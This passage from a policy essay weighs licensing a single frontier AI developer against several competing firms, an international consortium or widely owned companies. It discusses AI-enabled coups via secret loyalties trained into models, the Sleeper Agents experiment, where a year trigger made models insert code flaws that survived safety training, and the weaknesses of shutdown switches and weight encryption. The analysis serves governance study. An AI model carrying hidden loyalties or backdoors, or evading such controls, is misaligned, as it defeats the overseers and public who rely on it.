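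Other groups used different measures. Epoch AI, a research organisation, calculated the average delay on its own general index since January 2026. In October, its researcher Alexander Barry did the same for cyber skills in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that the UK AI Security Institute had models attempt hacking tasks and attack simulated networks. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports that Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, compared the length of tasks that models could complete half the time.

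| Who measured the delay (2026) | Skill | Delay of the best open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December | General | 93 days |
| Epoch AI, average since January | General | 4 months |
| Mozilla, in Tom's Hardware, September | Length of tasks | 4.4 months |
| UK AI Security Institute, in The Decoder, July | Cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, October | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |

These estimates use different tests and dates, so the table doesn't show that the delay is shrinking. The British institute did find that the delay fell in its own tests, from between six and ten months for most of 2025. All the figures compare publicly available models. Companies may have had stronger ones in private for some time, so the full gap between the leading developers and the best open-weight model could be larger.

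A short delay can also mean a large difference in ability if progress is fast. Epoch AI compares the average gap on its index to the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Few people own computers that can run the largest open-weight models. Kimi K3 takes up about 1.56 terabytes, and the setup Mozilla recommends uses at least 64 AI chips. That would stop a hobbyist but not a government or a large company.

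A single licensed American developer could delay the spread of advanced cyber skills, but could not keep them out of other hands for good while foreign developers kept publishing their models' weights. *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic first gave Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could build sophisticated cyberattacks on its own, only to selected defenders. About five months later, GLM-5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, had similarly strong skills. A delay of that length gives the government some time and lets defenders repair software.

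Restricting American companies would do little to lengthen the delay, because the best open-weight models are Chinese. The leading American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind on Raschka's measure. If a licence stopped Amazon from releasing a successor, users could still download the better Chinese model. The licence could slow Chinese developers if they learn a lot from American models, but nobody outside those companies knows how much they learn.

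The government would also have to set a capability limit above which only the licensee could train models. If it fixed the limit at the level of the best model in December 2026, and open-weight models kept their current pace, anyone could download a model above the limit by about March 2027, but other American companies would still not be allowed to train one. If the limit instead rose with the best open-weight model, other American companies could train models up to that level, and the licensee would have exclusive rights to only the latest few months of progress.

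## The power one licensed AI developer would hold

Exclusive rights to the latest few months of progress could still give a company great power if AI improved fast enough in those months. Hadshar and Davidson opposed a single developer mainly for this reason. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. No rival would have both the skill and the motive to expose the developer's misconduct.
2. The developer would be under less pressure to sell its best models, so it could keep them for its own use.
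3. It would work more closely with the president and senior officials, and the two sides would restrain each other less.
4. A small group could therefore use AI to take control of the country, and fewer people would be able to find out or resist.

### What competitors prevent

Competitors already expose some of each other's faults, as Amazon's researchers did when they got past Fable 5's safeguards. If the developer had no rivals, finding its faults would fall mainly to government inspectors and its own staff. Inspectors may not know what to look for. Employees who reported wrongdoing would risk losing their jobs at the only company in the country that trains frontier models, whereas now they can move to another.

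Competition also pushes a company to sell a new model before rivals catch up. Suppose a developer is using a new model privately and its nearest rival is two months behind. If the developer waits more than two months to sell it, customers can buy something just as good from the rival. A single licensed developer would have no domestic rival to set that deadline. Chinese open-weight models, which were about three months behind in December 2026, would set a later one, but Chinese companies could stop publishing their weights or fall further behind.

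Hadshar and Davidson think access to the best models will matter much more in future than it does now. If AI does most of the valuable work in science, law and business, people who can't buy the best models will be poorer than those who can, and less able to check what those with access are doing.

The third step rests on the fact that there is only one president. A single company could have all the White House attention that five companies would have to share. The developer would gain things it couldn't buy, such as intelligence reports and legal protection, and the government would come to rely on its models.

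### How AI could help a few people seize power

Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Hadshar developed the last step in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Anyone who wants to seize power today needs many soldiers, police and officials to obey, and attempts can fail because those people refuse. AI that could do their jobs would make their consent unnecessary. The paper describes three ways this might happen:

- A head of state replaces officials and soldiers with AI systems that obey only the leader.
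- Insiders at a developer train a secret loyalty into a model, which the government and armed forces later use without knowing about it.
- A few people keep for themselves models that are far better than anyone else's at planning, hacking or designing weapons.

Having a single developer makes secret loyalties in AI systems easier to hide, because fewer outsiders have the expertise to find them. It also makes it easier to keep the best models from everyone else. The number of developers matters less for openly loyal systems, because a president could order those from any of several contractors. Laws on how the government may use AI would do more to prevent such orders than a rule about the number of developers.

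Nobody has carried out a coup of this kind, so the argument rests on reasoning about motives and opportunities. Even officials who license one developer for good security reasons could leave its powers to a later government with worse intentions.

### Whether several developers would be safer

Having more developers also creates more places where a plot could start. Suppose insiders at any given company have a 2 per cent chance of trying to seize power each year, and a sole developer's insiders would succeed half the time. The yearly risk of a successful coup is then 1 per cent. With five companies, the yearly chance that somebody tries is almost 10 per cent. The total risk is lower than with one company only if rivals cut each plot's chance of success from 50 per cent to less than about 10 per cent.

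These figures are invented, but they show what the disagreement depends on. Rivals with nearly equal models could probably detect a plot and help the authorities resist it, so a large cut is plausible. But if one company were far ahead, the others might not be able to do much. People who wanted power would also have more reason to infiltrate a sole developer than one of five, which would raise the 2 per cent.

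One company could get far ahead even in a competitive market. If AI takes over most AI research, the company with the best models can use them to improve its next ones and widen its lead. Hadshar and Davidson worry that this lead could become so large that nobody could stop the company. They suggest having outsiders supervise how it trains and uses its models, and requiring it to sell cheap access to models close to its best.

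They also suggest making the leader sell its rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth as much effective computing power as its best model. Effective computing power counts better methods as well as more chips. If it grows tenfold a year, the buyers are about a year behind. If AI research speeds up and it grows tenfold in a month, they are about a month behind. The delay is therefore shorter when progress is faster, though a month might then matter as much as a year does now. The sales would also make theft easier, because more companies would hold the weights of powerful models.

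Competition can weaken a company's ability to refuse harmful work. Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, points out that if one developer gives up a profitable but harmful product, another may sell it instead. Similarly, a government that wants help with surveillance may turn to another developer if the first refuses. When Anthropic asked for limits on military use of its models, the Pentagon could look for other suppliers. If only one developer were licensed, the government would find it harder to replace that company after a refusal, but there would be no other developer to refuse if the company agreed.

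### Andreessen's claim and Altman's denial

A licensing system can also concentrate power by protecting companies that already lead. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen claims that officials in the Biden administration wanted to do this. According to Grabien's *Marc Andreessen on How the Biden Administration Wanted To Control AI*, he told the podcaster Joe Rogan that in "alarming" meetings in the spring of 2024, officials described a future with a few large AI companies under complete government control and told him that starting new ones was pointless.

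In December 2024 Andreessen told the journalist Bari Weiss that officials expected two or three big companies to work closely with the government, which would shield them from competition and tell them what to do. The advocacy group MRC Free Speech America (2026) quotes him as saying that start-ups were "not going to be allowed to exist".

Weiss asked Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, about this claim soon afterwards. In Fox Business' *ChatGPT CEO talks Elon Musk feud, criticizes Biden admin AI regulation*, Altman said he didn't think it was true and didn't know what Andreessen was referring to. He said he had been in a room with officials and other AI companies, but nobody had proposed letting only a few companies build AI in return for obedience. He also called regulation that reduces competition "a very bad thing".

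Both accounts could be honest, because the two men were describing different meetings. Altman can't know what officials told Andreessen when he wasn't there. Andreessen has not published notes or named the officials in these interviews, so nobody can ask them.

Each man also had something to gain. Andreessen's firm invests in start-ups, although it also has a stake in OpenAI. The Free Press' *Marc Andreessen on AI, Tech, Censorship, and Dining with Trump* reports that he gave at least $4.5 million to groups supporting Donald Trump's campaign, and discloses that he and his wife were small early investors in The Free Press. Altman's company would probably have been one of the few protected companies, so he had a reason to deny any such plan.

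Andreessen's business partner, Ben Horowitz, had given a milder account in July 2024. Techdirt's *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI* quotes him complaining that the White House thought start-ups wouldn't be important and that only a few companies would be able to produce big models. An official could have made that forecast without wanting to ban anyone, though a listener who already distrusted the administration might have heard it as a threat.

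The administration's public actions look more like Horowitz's version. Its one binding demand was that the top few developers share the results of their safety tests. Ben Buchanan, Biden's AI adviser, said in The Ezra Klein Show's *The Government Knows AGI is Coming* (2025) that it was wrong to call the demand regulatory capture, because the companies hadn't known it was coming and not all of them were pleased. Some chief executives told him that complying took one employee one day. The administration also reported in 2024 that it did not yet have evidence to justify restricting open-weight models, on which many start-ups depend.

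Buchanan was defending his own record, and public documents can't rule out private remarks by other officials. But the Biden administration took no public step towards allowing only two or three companies. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, revived the accusation in March 2026 during the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. He linked it to former Biden officials who had joined the company, but their moves don't show what anyone said in the 2024 meetings.

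Altman also gave a more general answer to the charge that big companies want rules to keep out small ones. He said safety rules should apply only to new and untested work at the frontier, which at the time meant work by OpenAI and a handful of others. Small companies would be exempt, but a start-up that came close to matching OpenAI would have to meet the rules just as it became a serious competitor. If another company held an exclusive licence, the start-up would have to stop advancing at that point.

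Techdirt reports complaints that the Trump administration's secret process for testing models gives larger companies an advantage over start-ups, as Andreessen had feared Biden would do.

### A developer that only does basic training

Hadshar and Davidson's design for a less dangerous monopoly would confine the licensee to pre-training and safety testing and leave private companies to adapt and sell its models. A hospital, for example, could choose between three medical versions of the same basic model.

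Hadshar and Davidson would also limit how the developer could use its money and influence. The law might restrict its right to earn profits, buy advertising, invest in media companies or lobby politicians. The developer might also have to publish what its models can do and how it assesses their risks, and stay somewhat independent of the government.

The private sellers would be useful watchdogs because they would have the skill to notice if their models stopped improving. But they would see only the models they received, so they might never know if the developer were secretly using something much better. They would also depend on the developer for everything they sold, which would give them a strong reason not to complain.

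Competing sellers might not remove a secret loyalty from the basic model either. Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic tested a similar problem in *Sleeper Agents* (2024). They trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, but to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. The hidden behaviour survived standard safety training. If one developer supplied the basic model, every company's version could inherit the same hidden fault, whereas models from separate developers probably would not share it.

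At first, a regulator could enforce the limits by taking the developer to court or withdrawing its licence, but that gets harder once the government depends on the developer's models for defence. Hadshar and Davidson also argue that a company with rivals has to sell good products to survive, while a monopoly sells them only because policy requires it to, and politicians can change the policy. They had not seen a plan that would stop a very powerful developer from ignoring its restrictions.

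Giving another body control of something the developer needs every day would partly address this problem. A separate agency could, for example, own the data centres and rent out computing power for approved training runs. It could then stop a run without winning an argument or a court case. But the agency and the developer would still answer to the same government, so this would do little to stop a president who controlled both.

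### MacAskill's Intelsat for AI

An international project would spread control over several governments. In *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (Forethought, 2026), the philosopher William MacAskill proposes a project modelled on Intelsat, the satellite organisation that COMSAT once managed. Its nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which supply essential parts of the chip industry. Members would ban frontier training outside the project, which would hire one or more AI companies to do the work.

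MacAskill tentatively prefers this to a national project or regulated private companies. He wants the project to have at least a temporary monopoly so that it can slow down at dangerous moments. He also expects a group of democracies to be safer than one, because each country would fear the others and insist on checks, and the rest would outvote a single leader with authoritarian ambitions.

Countries would vote according to their shares, and companies could buy shares but not vote. The last column of the table shows what would happen if companies bought all the shares on general sale and nobody cast the votes attached to them.

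| Holder | Shares | Votes if every share counts | Votes if companies own the shares on sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 52% | 52% | 67.5% |
| Eight other founders together | 15% | 15% | 19.5% |
| Countries that agree not to train frontier models | 10% | 10% | 13% |
| Other buyers | 23% | 23% | None |

Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions include the models' basic goals, the release of weights and the uses of the finished models. They would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of six of the nine founders. If every share counted, the United States would need virtually all the other founders' votes, or support from outside the group, to reach two-thirds. In the last column, it would have two-thirds by itself, and only the requirement that six founders agree would prevent it from making major decisions alone.

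Any four founders could therefore block a major decision. But MacAskill's examples of major decisions don't include starting a larger training run, so the United States might need the other founders' agreement only to use a dangerous model, not to train it.

The plan has physical safeguards in case the United States tries to take over. Half the data centres would be in other founding countries, and every founding country's leader would have access to switches that shut the centres down. The project would also encrypt the model weights, if this proved technically feasible, and give each founder a part. Nobody could decrypt them unless two-thirds of the founders agreed.

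These measures would work best against a slow or hesitant takeover. Computers normally have to decrypt a model to run it, so somebody who controlled an American data centre might copy the weights while the model was in use. American officials could also disconnect the switches on American soil. The other founders would still have the data centres on their own territory, and the Netherlands could stop deliveries of chipmaking machines, which would slow chip production but not shut down the chips the United States already had.

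MacAskill recognises that other countries have the most bargaining power before AGI exists. He suggests that they form a coalition early and threaten to withhold chips or machines if the United States insists on going it alone. But his draft treaty leaves the permanent arrangements until as late as five years after AGI, or 2045 if that comes sooner. The original Intelsat members renegotiated on a similar schedule and reduced American control, but a country that controlled AGI might have much less reason to give anything up.

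Bostrom mentions a discouraging precedent. Franklin Roosevelt and Winston Churchill agreed in writing to share work on the atomic bomb, but Congress cut off most of that cooperation in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. By then the United States had the bomb and no longer needed British help.

### Bostrom's widely owned companies

Bostrom would prefer to keep AI development in ordinary companies, let people all over the world buy shares in them, and have governments set the safety rules. He calls this "open global investment" and considers the existing industry a rough version of it. The model works with one company or several, and he takes no position on which is better. With one company, the United States could ban unlicensed AGI development and license only the chosen company.

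His main argument is that property law is old and familiar, while a new international body would take years to set up and nobody would know if it worked. Politicians and wealthy people who held shares in the company would also have a personal reason to oppose a government seizure. Foreign rivals could share in the company's profits, with each country limited to perhaps 20 per cent, so they might feel less need to race the company or sabotage it.

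Bostrom also argues that wide share ownership would be less unequal than an American government project. He measures inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same and close to 1 when one person has everything. Share ownership worldwide scores about 0.90 to 0.92. A project that belonged equally to all Americans, who are 4.2 per cent of the world's people, would score about 0.96.

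The comparison works better for profits than for control. Bostrom suggests several classes of shares, with 1, 10 or 1,000 votes each, and would let founders hold some of the shares with the most votes. If founders owned 1 per cent of the shares, all with 1,000 votes, and the public owned the rest with one vote each, the founders would have 91 per cent of the votes. Bostrom says the numbers are illustrations and that voting power should ideally be spread widely, but the founders of a successful company would have little reason to agree to spread it.

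The host government would be the main enforcer. It could block products, stop training until the company met safety standards and place its own staff inside, as the Pentagon does at arms manufacturers. But Bostrom also wants to make the company very hard to seize. The company would keep some data centres and model weights abroad, and the government would promise not to nationalise it. Those protections would help an innocent company resist a greedy government, but they would equally hinder a responsible government trying to take control of a dangerous company.

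He suggests giving foreign governments a way to stop the data centres too. Each would regularly send a coded message, and the centres would run only while enough messages arrived. With nine countries and a minimum of four messages, the centres would stop if six or more countries stayed silent. This is safer than a switch that any one country could use, because a single hostile or careless government couldn't shut everything down. But it would still depend on the host country not tampering with the equipment.

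Bostrom accepts that ordinary regulation would be too slow if AI improved very quickly. He proposes that the company meet regularly with a government task force or put officials on a permanent oversight board. Either would help the government keep up, but would also create the close relationship between the developer and the executive branch that worries Hadshar and Davidson. Shareholders could object, but they would also profit from the arrangement.

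### Private control and public ownership

Andreessen rejects government control of AI partly because he fears censorship, which he considers far more dangerous in AI than on social media. A government that directed two or three companies could influence the answers most people got from AI systems. He would leave development to competing companies, including start-ups.

But Andreessen also told Weiss that every society is an oligarchy, because small groups can organise and large ones can't. If he is right, keeping officials out of AI would leave the power with investors and the heads of companies, whom voters can't remove as they can a president. The case for private control is therefore stronger when there are many companies than when there are two or three.

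Supporters of open-weight models want to spread power further. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) lists preventing a few companies from monopolising AI among the benefits of publishing weights. No government or company could cut users off, because nobody can recall the copies they have downloaded. But criminals would keep their copies too, and as Buchanan noted, users can easily remove the safeguards.

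In the same article, Altman argues that the government should control the tools and decisions, so that democratic processes manage them rather than any one company. This is consistent with his earlier support for competition, since a government can set limits for several companies. But his argument depends on the government staying under democratic control, which a coup would end.

In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, expected the US government to take charge of AGI development and thought it should, because a start-up was no more fit to handle superintelligence than to build atomic bombs. He trusted the courts, Congress and the military chain of command more than a company's board. His argument is strongest against private control by one person, but under government control those institutions would have to restrain a president who had the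 most powerful AI in the country.

Public ownership would remove one problem that the United States had with USEC, whose shareholders gained when it imported less Russian uranium. A public developer could accept lower profits for the sake of safety. Public ownership would also end the separation between the developer and the executive, which Bostrom counts as a protection because each can resist the other.

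In *The National Security Case for Public AI* (2024), Ganesh Sitaraman and Alex Pascal proposed that the government build and run its own AI systems alongside regulated private companies, so that it wouldn't depend on a few suppliers. This would give officials their own experts and let them check what companies told them. The main obstacle is cost. MacAskill expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade if current trends continue, and a public developer that couldn't keep up would be a poor check on the private ones.
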